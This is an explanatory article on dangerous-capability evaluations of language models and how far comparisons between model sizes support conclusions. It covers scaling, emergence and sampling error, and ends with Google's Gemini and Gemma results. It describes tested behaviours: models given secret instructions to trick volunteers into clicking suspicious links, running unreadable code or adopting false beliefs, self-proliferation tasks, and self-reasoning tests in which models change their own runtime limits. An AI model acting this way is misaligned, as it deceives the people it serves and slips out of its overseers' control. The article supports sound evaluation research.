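# How dangerous-capability evaluations vary with model size, and what size comparisons can show

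## What the tests measure and what "model size" means

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training it can hold a conversation, write programs and operate other software. Companies usually release these models in families. A family is a set of models from one generation, built with similar data and methods but in different sizes, so that customers can choose between more capable models and cheaper ones. Siblings are models in the same family that differ in size.

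Developers also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would allow large-scale harm. These evaluations measure only ability, and different tests are needed to find out whether the model tends to do the harmful thing. Google's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the company's first Gemini models, describes them as an early warning system that points to where safety work will be needed. Developers often have models of different sizes from the same family, so they can run the same test on more than one size, and people draw large conclusions from the differences.

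### The four areas

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, describes a typical persuasion test. A volunteer chats with a model that appears to be a study helper but has secret instructions to get the volunteer to click a suspicious link. The score is the share of volunteers who click.

**Cyber-offence.** The usual test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a hacking exercise in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string from a test system. In the Gemma 2 tests, the model had to break into a simulated server and retrieve a piece of secret information.

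**Self-proliferation** means that a model acquires resources and runs copies of itself without human help; self-replication is the copying part alone. One of Google DeepMind's tasks was to set up an open-source language model on a cloud server. Such tasks have many steps, so evaluators report end-to-end success (the model completed the whole task unaided) and separately count the intermediate steps, or milestones, that the model completed.

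**Self-reasoning** tests measure how well a model reasons about itself and its situation, including what it is and where it runs. Google called this "situational awareness" and tested whether Gemini models would examine and modify the software around them when they had a reason to. For example, a model might have to answer a question about a document that exceeds its reading limit, on a machine where it could change that limit. Self-reasoning includes evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use.

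Developers also test models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, largely with multiple-choice questions. In the four areas above, the model has to act on a person, a computer or its own surroundings, so its scores depend on more than what it knows.

### Four ways to measure size

The simplest measure of model size is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the network that training sets. A model family can span a wide range of sizes. A table in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and nine of the older OPT family, from 125 million to 175 billion. The sizes in model names are approximate. Gemma 2 "2B" has about 2.6 billion parameters, including 0.6 billion in its embedding table, which turns pieces of text into numbers. The 27B model is 10.4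 times as large as the 2B model if embedding parameters are counted, and 12.9 times as large if they are not.

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, and a single parameter count doesn't adequately describe their size. The network contains many alternative blocks ("experts"), and a small routing component picks a few of them for each piece of text. Total parameters include everything stored, while active parameters are only those used to process a given piece. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives both figures for two models. The larger has 116.8 billion total parameters and 5.1 billion active; the smaller has 20.9 billion and 3.6 billion. Each layer has 128 experts in the larger model and 32 in the smaller, but both use only four at a time, which is why the models differ much more in total parameters than in active ones.

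Training tokens are the amount of text a model learns from, counted in words or fragments of words. Parameters and tokens together give the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training. To make a prediction, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four operations more. For a model that uses all its parameters all the time (a "dense" model), this gives

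C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens comes to

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.68 × 10^23 FLOP.

Models with the same training compute can differ in size, because doubling the number of parameters, N, and halving the amount of training text leaves the compute figure unchanged. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters. Effective compute adjusts training compute for better algorithms.

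How much bigger is the bigger sibling, then? For the two families whose reports give enough detail, it depends heavily on the measure:

| Larger sibling relative to smaller | Gemma 2 27B against 2B | gpt-oss-120b against 20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 10.4 times | 5.6 times |
| Active parameters | 10.4 times (dense) | 1.4 times |
| Training tokens | 6.5 times (13 trillion against 2 trillion) | not published |
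| Training compute | about 68 times, by the formula | almost 10 times, in GPU-hours |

In the gpt-oss column, the models differ 1.4-fold in active parameters but nearly tenfold in training time. The difference in parameters cannot explain most of that gap, so the rest must come from more text or less efficient use of the chips. OpenAI gives the amount of data only as "trillions of tokens", so it is unclear how much each contributed.

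The better measure probably depends on the ability being tested. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested about 200 models on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explained 41%, which is consistent with the idea that a model stores facts across all its experts. The pattern looks different for reasoning. With both gpt-oss models at their highest reasoning setting, the larger scored 80.1% on a set of hard science questions and the smaller 71.5%, a gap OpenAI attributed to the smaller model's size. On a 2025 mathematics competition, with tools, the smaller model scored slightly higher, 98.7% to 97.9%.

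### When the size is secret

For most leading commercial models, none of these figures is public. Google gave parameter counts only for the two smallest Gemini 1.0 models, both versions of Nano (1.8 billion and 3.25 billion), and described Pro and Ultra in terms such as "performance-optimized". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers' transparency out of 100 each year, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

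Researchers therefore use the product tier (Anthropic, for example, sells Opus above Sonnet above Haiku) or the price as a proxy for size. The tier seems to rank models correctly within one generation. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, had models supply the next word in passages from 37 famous texts, because larger models should memorise more of them. After calibrating the method on 19 open models of known size, Nikolić computed minimum sizes for 21 closed ones. Within each generation, the minimums followed the order of the tiers, although the method did not use that order as an input.

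A model's tier is a poor guide to its size across generations. The minimum size for Google's Flash tier rose from 104 billion parameters in version 2.5 to 405 billion in version 3, while the minimum for OpenAI's "mini" tier stayed at 12 billion from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4. Nikolić says a change in architecture, rather than size, might explain the jump at Google. Either way, someone who compares an old Flash model with a new one cannot know that size was held constant.

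Even within a generation, a higher price may not mean a larger model. OpenAI's more expensive "Pro" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored only about one percentage point above the standard versions on Li's factual questions. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro also gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the obscure questions that both got wrong, which models from different companies almost never do. Li concludes that the two share their parameters, and that the Pro tier mostly adds post-training (training after the main run, which changes behaviour without changing size) and more running time.

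Neither method is nearly accurate enough to replace a published figure. Li's estimates are uncertain by about a factor of three in either direction, and they fall when a model refuses more questions. The estimate for Claude Opus drops from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which Li attributes to refusals. Nikolić's minimums can be far below the true size. For one open model with a trillion parameters, the method gave 111 billion.

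Because of this secrecy, an outsider who sees a higher tier do better on a hacking test cannot tell whether more parameters, better data or better algorithms made the difference. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes the general point that the information available about a model determines what kinds of inference the model can support. A comparison of tiers can rank products, but without parameter counts it cannot show how much performance improves with size.

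### Where siblings come from

A developer can make sibling models by running the same training procedure at different sizes, but the runs rarely differ only in size. Google trained the smaller Gemini models on "significantly more tokens", because extra training improves a small model's performance without increasing the computing power needed to run it.

The other route is distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from a large one (the teacher). In ordinary training the network sees a stretch of text and learns to give high probability to the one token that actually came next. In distillation it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Formally, training minimises

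Σ −P_T(x | context) × log P_S(x | context),

where the sum runs over possible tokens x, P_T is the teacher's probability and P_S the student's. The student gets more information from each token this way: it learns which continuations were plausible as well as the one that occurred.

Distillation can considerably affect size comparisons. Google DeepMind trained two versions of a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens each, one in the ordinary way and one by distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. Averaged over three benchmarks, the ordinary version scored 60.3 and the distilled one 67.7. In a companion experiment on prediction error, a distilled model with 400 million parameters did as well as an ordinary model 2.5 times its size, with 1 billion parameters.

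In the released Gemma 2 family, the 2B and 9B models are distilled, but the 27B is not. The Nano models in the Gemini 1.0 family are also distilled from larger Gemini models. Differences in test results within either family can therefore reflect training method as well as size. Because only the smaller models benefit from distillation, the gap between small and large models will tend to look narrower than size alone would make it. The compute formula also leaves out the compute used by the teacher model.

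### Three claims that rest on size comparisons

People use results from siblings to support three different claims, and some safety policies and laws lean on them:

1. Size causes the capability.
2. A smaller sibling is no more dangerous than the largest one, so testing the largest is enough.
3. The trend across existing sizes forecasts what the next, larger model will be able to do.

The causal claim is plausible largely because of scaling laws. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) summarises these laws as showing that a language model gets smoothly better at predicting text when developers increase parameters, data and compute together in the right proportions. Because all three increase together, the laws don't isolate the effect of size, and predicting text is quite different from breaking into a server. Attributing a difference in capability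 to size itself requires comparing models from the same family that are alike in everything else. Commercial families seldom meet that condition, as Gemma 2 illustrates.

Size also seems to matter more for some parts of a capability than for others. Li found that, among open models of a given size, scores on hard science questions rose about two percentage points a month as newer models came out, while recall of obscure facts barely changed. Other improvements seem to make up for having fewer parameters much more easily in reasoning than in storing facts, and a task like hacking presumably requires both.

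When developers don't disclose a model's size, researchers can instead use a general capability score computed from many benchmarks. Kearns analysed a large public collection of benchmark results and found that the main factor behind the scores appears to be a proxy for model size. A correlation between such a score and a dangerous-capability test may therefore reflect the test's correlation with size, so it may not be separate evidence.

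The claim about smaller siblings requires only that a smaller model never outscores its larger sibling on a test that matters, whatever the reason. Developers act on a similar assumption. The Gemma 2 report gives hacking, self-proliferation and persuasion results only for the 27B model, and OpenAI's announced finding that its open models stay below its danger thresholds is about gpt-oss-120b. On ordinary benchmarks, the larger sibling mostly scores higher. The exceptions between the gpt-oss models are small, and the one in mathematics comes from a test where both scored near the maximum.

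A smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one without being more capable. The larger gpt-oss model needs a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, while the smaller one runs on machines with 16 GB, which lets many more people use and alter it. The smaller model also has an advantage in self-replication, because it has only 12.8 GiB to copy, compared with 60.8 GiB for the larger one.

Forecasting requires the most assumptions: the sizes must be known, the curve must keep its shape beyond the last point, and the developer must build the next model in much the same way as the last. It also assumes that the next model will be larger, and estimates for OpenAI's recent models cast doubt on that. Nikolić puts the minimum size of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 at 111 billion parameters each. Li's estimates are roughly ten times higher but show no growth from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 either. If that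 is right, OpenAI improved its models over those generations by some means other than adding parameters, and a forecast based on size would have predicted no change.

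## Why capability curves bend or jump, and what a few sizes can show

A forecast from size needs a curve that keeps its shape as models grow. Training loss comes close to that. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text: it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, which in simpler letters is

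L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b,

where N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and researchers fit the other five constants to data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became. The other two terms shrink steadily, so nothing in the formula allows a jump. If a developer splits the training compute C between N and D in the best way, the part of the loss above E falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)), which is also smooth.

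Scores on particular tasks are much less orderly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, or showed no usable trend.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jumps have attracted the most attention. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Performance stays near chance up to some scale, then rises well above chance. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion.

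For safety testing, the worrying case is a test that every existing model fails, because a larger model may still pass it. Wei and colleagues describe an example. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be to blame. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed, so GPT-3's failure was not a limit of the technology.

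The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models, however. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance on 14 tasks where the larger GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not, perhaps because its training data was better.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, appeared under two metrics. Both are all-or-nothing. One gives a point only if the output matches the target text exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the mechanism with a simple model in which a hidden score z rises gradually with scale s, as z = a log s + b, and the test records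 only whether z is above some threshold. The recorded ability then jumps from 0 to 1 at a single scale, even though z rises gradually throughout.

### How small gains per step become a jump

Exact matching is a special case of something that affects every long task. Suppose a task has k steps, each succeeds with probability p, and success on one step tells us nothing about success on another. The chance of getting through two steps is p × p, and the chance of getting through all of them is

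P(whole task) = p^k.

For a task with 30 steps:

| Success rate per step | Whole task completed | Average steps completed before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.002% | 2.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 8.6 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 14.9 |
| 0.98 | 55% | 22.3 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 25.8 |

(The step counts come from p(1 − p^k)/(1 − p), which assumes that a run ends at its first failure.) Raising the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.99 takes the model from almost always failing the task to usually completing it. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.80 is a slightly larger improvement, but an evaluator who records only completed tasks will not see it.

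To bring size in, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters. The probability of a correct token is then exp(−(c/N)^a), with c and a positive constants, and the probability of k correct tokens in a row is

exp(−k × (c/N)^a).

The success rate depends on k and N only through k/N^a, so a longer task has the same curve, shifted towards larger models. If a were 0.5, a task twice as long would need a model four times as large for the same success rate.

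A well-known example of emergence shows how scoring only whole answers can make progress seem to speed up. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the accuracy of three models on three-digit addition: 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Accuracy rises by about 21 percentage points per tenfold increase in size over the first interval and 64 over the second, so progress seems to speed up sharply. If each answer is treated as three independent digits (a rough assumption, since some sums have four), the cube roots of the scores give accuracies per digit of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Accuracy per digit rises by about 64 points per tenfold increase over the first interval and 44 over the second, so progress no longer speeds up.

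Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on real outputs from the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved fairly steadily with model size instead of jumping. With many more test questions, they also found that the small models, which had seemed unable to do the task, got exact answers more often than chance.

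The independence assumption is false for real models, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) argues that errors at different points of one output are correlated, and agents doing long tasks give further reasons for doubt:

- Steps can share a cause of failure. Suppose a model understands the target system in half its runs and never fails there, while in the other half it succeeds at 90% of steps. Its average success rate per step is 95%, but it completes the 30-step task 52% of the time, and the formula would give 21%.
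- Steps differ in difficulty. With 29 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.10, the model completes the task about 7% of the time. Putting the average rate per step into the formula would give 30%.
- Agents can recover. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps, notices each failure and gets one fresh attempt has an effective rate of 99%, which raises whole-task success from 4% to 74%.

The last of these probably matters a lot for hacking and self-replication, because a modest improvement in noticing mistakes could look like a sudden new ability. In general, p^k explains well why long tasks have steep curves, but it is a poor way to calculate a particular model's success rate.

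### What later work found

Some jumps remain after a change of metric. Wei and colleagues had already considered partial credit. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved among small models while the scores stayed flat, which fits the mirage account. But Berti and colleagues point out that Wei's team also found four tasks, including French–English translation, where scores with partial credit still jumped. Berti and colleagues also doubt that counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic ability. A model that gives 2724 for 4237 + 5487 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

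*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On two exam-style benchmarks, the probability that the models gave to the correct answer began to improve only once loss had dropped below a certain point. This jump in a continuous metric came at roughly the same loss regardless of model size, so a small model with enough training could reach it too. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary.

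Some tasks also have a true minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, whatever the metric. The problem is artificial, and it's unclear how many practical tasks have a similar bottleneck.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give a third explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which is that the jumps are real but partly a matter of luck. They trained hundreds of small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. As size increased, the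 most common result jumped, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A comparison of siblings with one run per size could therefore show a smooth rise or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the seed.

The same team then randomised some of the weights at the top of two Qwen2.5 models and retrained each model 80 times on a mixture that included 10% exam questions. The runs at 0.5 billion parameters split into a cluster near 0% and a cluster at or above 25%, the chance level. The runs at 1.5 billion all scored around chance or better. The split at the smaller size also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it. Retraining part of a model is only a stand-in for training it from scratch, and nobody has repeated the experiment at commercial scale because of the cost. But a commercial family normally offers one finished model per size, so some of the difference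 between two sizes could be random variation between training runs.

On the other side, Berti and colleagues report an analysis by Sun and Wang of two public leaderboards, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Pooling so many families would tend to blur jumps that occur at different sizes in different families, so this is weaker evidence against emergence than it appears from the numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still presents the matter as contested.

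All-or-nothing scoring seems to account for many of the published jumps, though clearly not all. This is less reassuring for dangerous capabilities than the word "mirage" implies. A break-in that is 95% complete has usually failed, so whole-task success is what matters in practice, even when it gives a distorted picture of the underlying progress. Evaluations should therefore measure the individual steps as well.

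### Floors, ceilings and milestones

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that every model fails, and a ceiling effect when it is so easy that every model succeeds. In both cases, models of different sizes get similar scores even if their abilities differ. The mathematics competition on which both gpt-oss models scored about 98% shows a ceiling effect. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is 25%, the average score from random guessing.

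The gap between two sibling models therefore depends on the test as much as on the models. If one model succeeds at 90% of steps and the other at 99%, they differ by 9 percentage points on a one-step task, by 70 on a 30-step task, and by only 5 on a 300-step task, where even the better model fails 95% of the time. Three evaluators who each used one of these tasks could report their results accurately and still disagree about how much size matters.

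Counting the milestones each model reaches can show a gradient between sizes long before any model finishes the task. In the table above, the models at 0.70 and 0.80 both have an end-to-end success rate of practically zero, but they get through an average of 2.3 and 4.0 steps respectively. A rising milestone count is weaker evidence about when the first complete success will come, because early milestones often need only ordinary computer skills, and a single hard step near the end can hold the success rate down while the count keeps growing.

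Many capability curves have both a floor and a ceiling, which gives them an S shape. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted such a curve to thousands of models on six benchmarks:

score = y₀ + H / (1 + e^−(a + βz)),

where z is the logarithm of training compute, y₀ is the floor and y₀ + H the ceiling. They fitted it to the 98th percentile of scores, so that it describes what good post-training can get out of a given amount of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve gives 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

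A short stretch of an S-curve can look like no trend, rapid growth or a plateau. For example, on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions, Lourie, Hu and Cho found no trend in one set of models but a fairly clear one in another set that covered a wider range of loss.

### How much a few sizes can show

Suppose a model family has two members, one with 1 billion parameters that scores 10% and one with 10 billion that scores 20%. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in size adds 10 points. On a power law, each tenfold increase doubles the score. Both curves fit the two scores exactly, and so does an S-curve that levels off at 21%. For a model with 1,000 billion parameters, the logarithmic curve predicts 40%, the power law 80% and the S-curve 21%. The data give no reason to prefer one curve over the others, because any rising curve with two adjustable constants can fit two points.

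A third size makes it possible to test a curve with two constants, because the curve may not fit all three points. At 100 billion parameters, the logarithm predicts 30% and the power law 40%. But with 50 attempts, a score of 35% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the result could easily be compatible with both. A curve with a third constant, such as an adjustable ceiling, will usually fit all three points, which again leaves nothing to test. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) fitted a straight line to four sizes to avoid reading too much into so few points. That was sensible, but it leaves the shape of the curve mostly unexamined. The same difficulty arises with evaluation awareness, for which researchers dispute a claimed power law.

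The spacing between model sizes also affects how a capability curve looks. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so any improvement between those two sizes, however gradual, appears as a single step.

### How much a few attempts can show

Agent tasks such as self-replication are slow and expensive to run, so evaluators often make only a small number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a true rate r, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

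(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 26%. It could therefore still succeed one time in four, which for a dangerous task is very different from being unable to do it. Thirty failures without a success lower the bound to about 10%, and roughly 300 lower it to 1%.

Detecting a difference between sibling models takes even more attempts. Suppose the smaller model fails all ten of its attempts and the larger succeeds in three of ten. If the two were equally capable, three successes falling at random among the twenty attempts would all go to the larger model about 11% of the time. If the larger model had succeeded four times instead, the figure would be about 4%.

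More attempts reduce the uncertainty about one finished model, but only more training runs can reveal the variation that Zhao and colleagues found between runs.

### What a good size study needs

The training data should be the same at every size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, even if their architectures differ. When the data differ, loss is a poor measure of capability. In the 2025 reanalysis, changing the text used to measure loss changed which of two training datasets looked better for a question-answering task.

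The small models also need a careful search for good training settings, such as the learning rate. In models of 4 to 34 million parameters, Lourie, Cho and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per size, and an accurate one only when they tried 256. Fewer combinations work well for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A study that tries too few will tend to understate what its small models can do and exaggerate the effect of size.

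Models of every size in a comparison should get the same post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that models straight from the main training run quite often score lower than others trained with less compute, while the best scores after post-training rise with compute much more consistently. Evaluators should also put the same effort into elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, fine-tuning and running time to bring out what a model can do. If the largest model gets the most elicitation effort, part of its lead will come from that effort rather than from its size.

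A study also needs many sizes over a wide range, with several training runs at each size where the budget allows. The researchers should register their plan before they see results, because they can choose the metric, the measure of size, the type of curve and the definition of a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues, for instance, counted an ability as possibly emergent only if the total improvement was more than 100 times the typical change from one size to the next. Berti and colleagues consider that far too strict, and point out that scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% at successive sizes would give a ratio of only 8.5.

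Few studies meet these conditions. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, surveys work on how safety-related behaviour changes with size and notes that most comparisons use two to five sizes. Canale also ran an experiment with a registered plan, applying the same recipe to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It measured how much corrective training models of each size needed, not a dangerous capability. The amount needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size, and the amount for risky stated attitudes grew roughly as the square root of size, although both curves became steeper among the largest models. The experiment did not determine the trend for the other two behaviours, flattering the user and responding to a hidden trigger that Canale had planted.

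## Google's own tests of Gemini and Gemma models of different sizes

Google's tests of its early Gemini and Gemma models meet few of these conditions, but they cover all four areas and show how a developer compared its own models. They date from 2023 and 2024, before Google published results against formal capability thresholds, and much stronger models have since overtaken those tested. The middle-sized Gemma 2 model ranked 25th of 62 tracked models at its release in June 2024 and now ranks 199th of 240, according to *Gemma 2 9B*, an entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's model database.

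The results include only one pair of models from the same family and generation, Gemini 1.0 Pro and the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google has not disclosed their sizes, but it did say that training Pro took "a fraction of the Ultra's resources". Gemini 1.5 Pro belongs to the next generation. Google DeepMind tested only the 27B version of Gemma 2 and compared its hacking results with those of CodeGemma 7B, a programming model. According to *CodeGemma* (2024), the developers trained a first-generation Gemma model on roughly 500 billion to 1 trillion more tokens, mostly code. CodeGemma 7B therefore differs from Gemma 2 27B in generation and training as well as in size.

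The two main reports give scores for some combinations of model and area, and only a verbal summary for others:

| Area | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 27B | CodeGemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | scores | scores | scores | scores | none |
| Cyber-offence | summary | scores | scores | scores | scores |
| Self-proliferation | summary | scores | scores | scores | none |
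| Self-reasoning | summary | summary | none | none | none |

Google's testing policy probably explains some of the gaps. Google checked every released Gemini model against its content rules, but ran dangerous-capability evaluations only on certain versions "with greater or new capabilities". The outside groups that tested Gemini 1.0 for hacking and autonomous replication had access only to Ultra. Both choices make sense if smaller models in a family are never more dangerous than the largest one, but they leave little data for checking that assumption.

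### Persuasion

Persuasion is the only area with scores for both Ultra and Pro. Ultra did better on ordinary benchmarks, beating Pro on all nine tests in Google's main table of text results. It scored 53.2% against Pro's 32.6% on competition mathematics, and 74.4% against 67.7% on a programming test. If persuasion depended mainly on general ability, Ultra should have beaten Pro on most of the persuasion tests too.

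In the study-helper test, the model had one of three secret goals: to get the volunteer to click a suspicious link, look up a researcher's email address, or run unreadable code in their browser.

| Volunteers who did as the model wanted | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the link | 43% | 18% | 36% | 34% |
| Found the information | 4% | 18% | 12% | 9% |
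| Ran the code | 4% | 14% | 17% | 11% |

Pro, the smaller model, did more than twice as well as Ultra with the link and much worse with the other two requests. Google DeepMind gives no sample size for these tasks, so readers can't calculate a margin of error from the published figures. All six percentages for Pro and Ultra would fit groups of either 28 or 100 people. With 100 people per model, the 25-point gap on the link would have a margin of about 12 points, and the other two gaps would also be larger than their margins. With 28, the margin on the link would be about 23 points, and the other two gaps could easily be chance. The link result, which favours the smaller model, is therefore the best supported of the three, though even that support could be weak.

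Google DeepMind thinks all the models had some success because the setting encouraged trust. The volunteers came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they may have treated clicking the link as part of the job. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a stranger would click. The setting could also narrow the differences between models, since some volunteers would have complied with any of them.

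A second test measured rapport. Each volunteer and the model played two friends catching up after a long time apart, and the volunteer then rated the conversation. These are the shares who agreed or strongly agreed with each description:

| Volunteers who agreed | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt a personal connection | 65% | 69% | 82% | 80% |
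| Would speak again | 53% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Funny | 32% | 38% | 69% | 60% |
| Interesting | 68% | 65% | 81% | 81% |
| Kind | 78% | 86% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 66% | 63% | 69% | 65% |
| Good listener | 81% | 74% | 90% | 83% |
| Average of the seven | 63% | 66% | 79% | 76% |

Ultra did better than Pro on four descriptions and worse on three. The largest gap, 12 points on wanting to speak again, would have a margin of error of about 13 points even if 100 people had rated each model, and the sample may have been 100 people in total. The two newer models averaged 10 to 16 points more than the two older ones, while Pro and Ultra differed by only 2. The changes between generations seem to have affected rapport much more than the difference in size between Pro and Ultra did.

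In the false-belief test, the model discussed simple factual questions with volunteers, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. It argued for the right answer in half of the conversations and the wrong one in the other half. The volunteers stated their belief and their confidence before and after. When arguing for the truth, all the models moved beliefs by a similar amount, 18 to 22 points, and human persuaders moved them by 20. When arguing for the falsehood, Pro moved beliefs 9 points towards it and Ultra moved them 1 point, each with a margin of 4. Gemini 1.5 Pro moved them 3 points towards the falsehood, and Gemma 2 27B moved them 1 point away from it. Human persuaders moved them 23 points towards it, but with a margin of 14.

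The 8-point gap between Pro and Ultra has a margin of error of about 6 points, so on its own it would be hard to attribute to chance. But it is one of 13 comparisons between sibling models in these persuasion tests. If there were no real differences and the 13 results were independent, at least one gap this extreme would appear about 7% of the time.

Ultra's low score might also reflect a difference in tendency, even though the test is supposed to measure ability. A model that post-training has made less likely to argue for a falsehood will score badly whether or not it could do so convincingly.

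The last test used real money. Volunteers learned that they would get a £20 bonus and could give part of it to charity, and the model tried to make them give as much as possible.

| Condition, from highest to lowest | Average donation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | £4.10 | £3.20 to £5.00 |
| Gemma 2 27B | £3.72 | £2.65 to £4.79 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | £3.45 | £2.41 to £4.49 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | £3.15 | £2.16 to £4.14 |
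| No chatbot | £2.61 | £1.91 to £3.31 |

Google DeepMind reported no significant difference between the models, or between the models and no chatbot. That is right for Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, whose gap of £0.95 is within the margin of error of about £1.34. It seems a little too cautious for Pro against no chatbot, where the gap of £1.49 exceeds the margin of about £1.14. Ultra raised the least money of any model, despite being larger than Pro.

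Pro did better on seven of the 13 measures and Ultra on six. The measures overlap considerably, since seven of them come from one questionnaire, so this tally isn't a proper statistical test. But it is very different from the benchmark results, where Ultra did better every time. Google described the overall results of the Gemini 1.0 persuasion tests as "mixed". Model size could still have a moderate effect, because studies this small would often miss one.

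### Cyber-offence

The hacking tests used three sets of challenges. The easiest was InterCode-CTF, a public collection. The other two were Google DeepMind's internal suite and a set based on Hack The Box, a platform where people practise hacking.

| Challenges solved | InterCode-CTF | Internal suite | Hack The Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 12 of 76 (16%) | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 28 of 76 (37%) | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
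| Gemma 2 27B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 1 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 of 76 (82%) | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

Google DeepMind left out InterCode challenges that need internet access for security reasons, so these percentages are not comparable with other developers' scores on the same collection. Every model failed all 13 Hack The Box challenges, a floor effect that prevents these results from distinguishing the models. Thirteen failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 21% on similar challenges.

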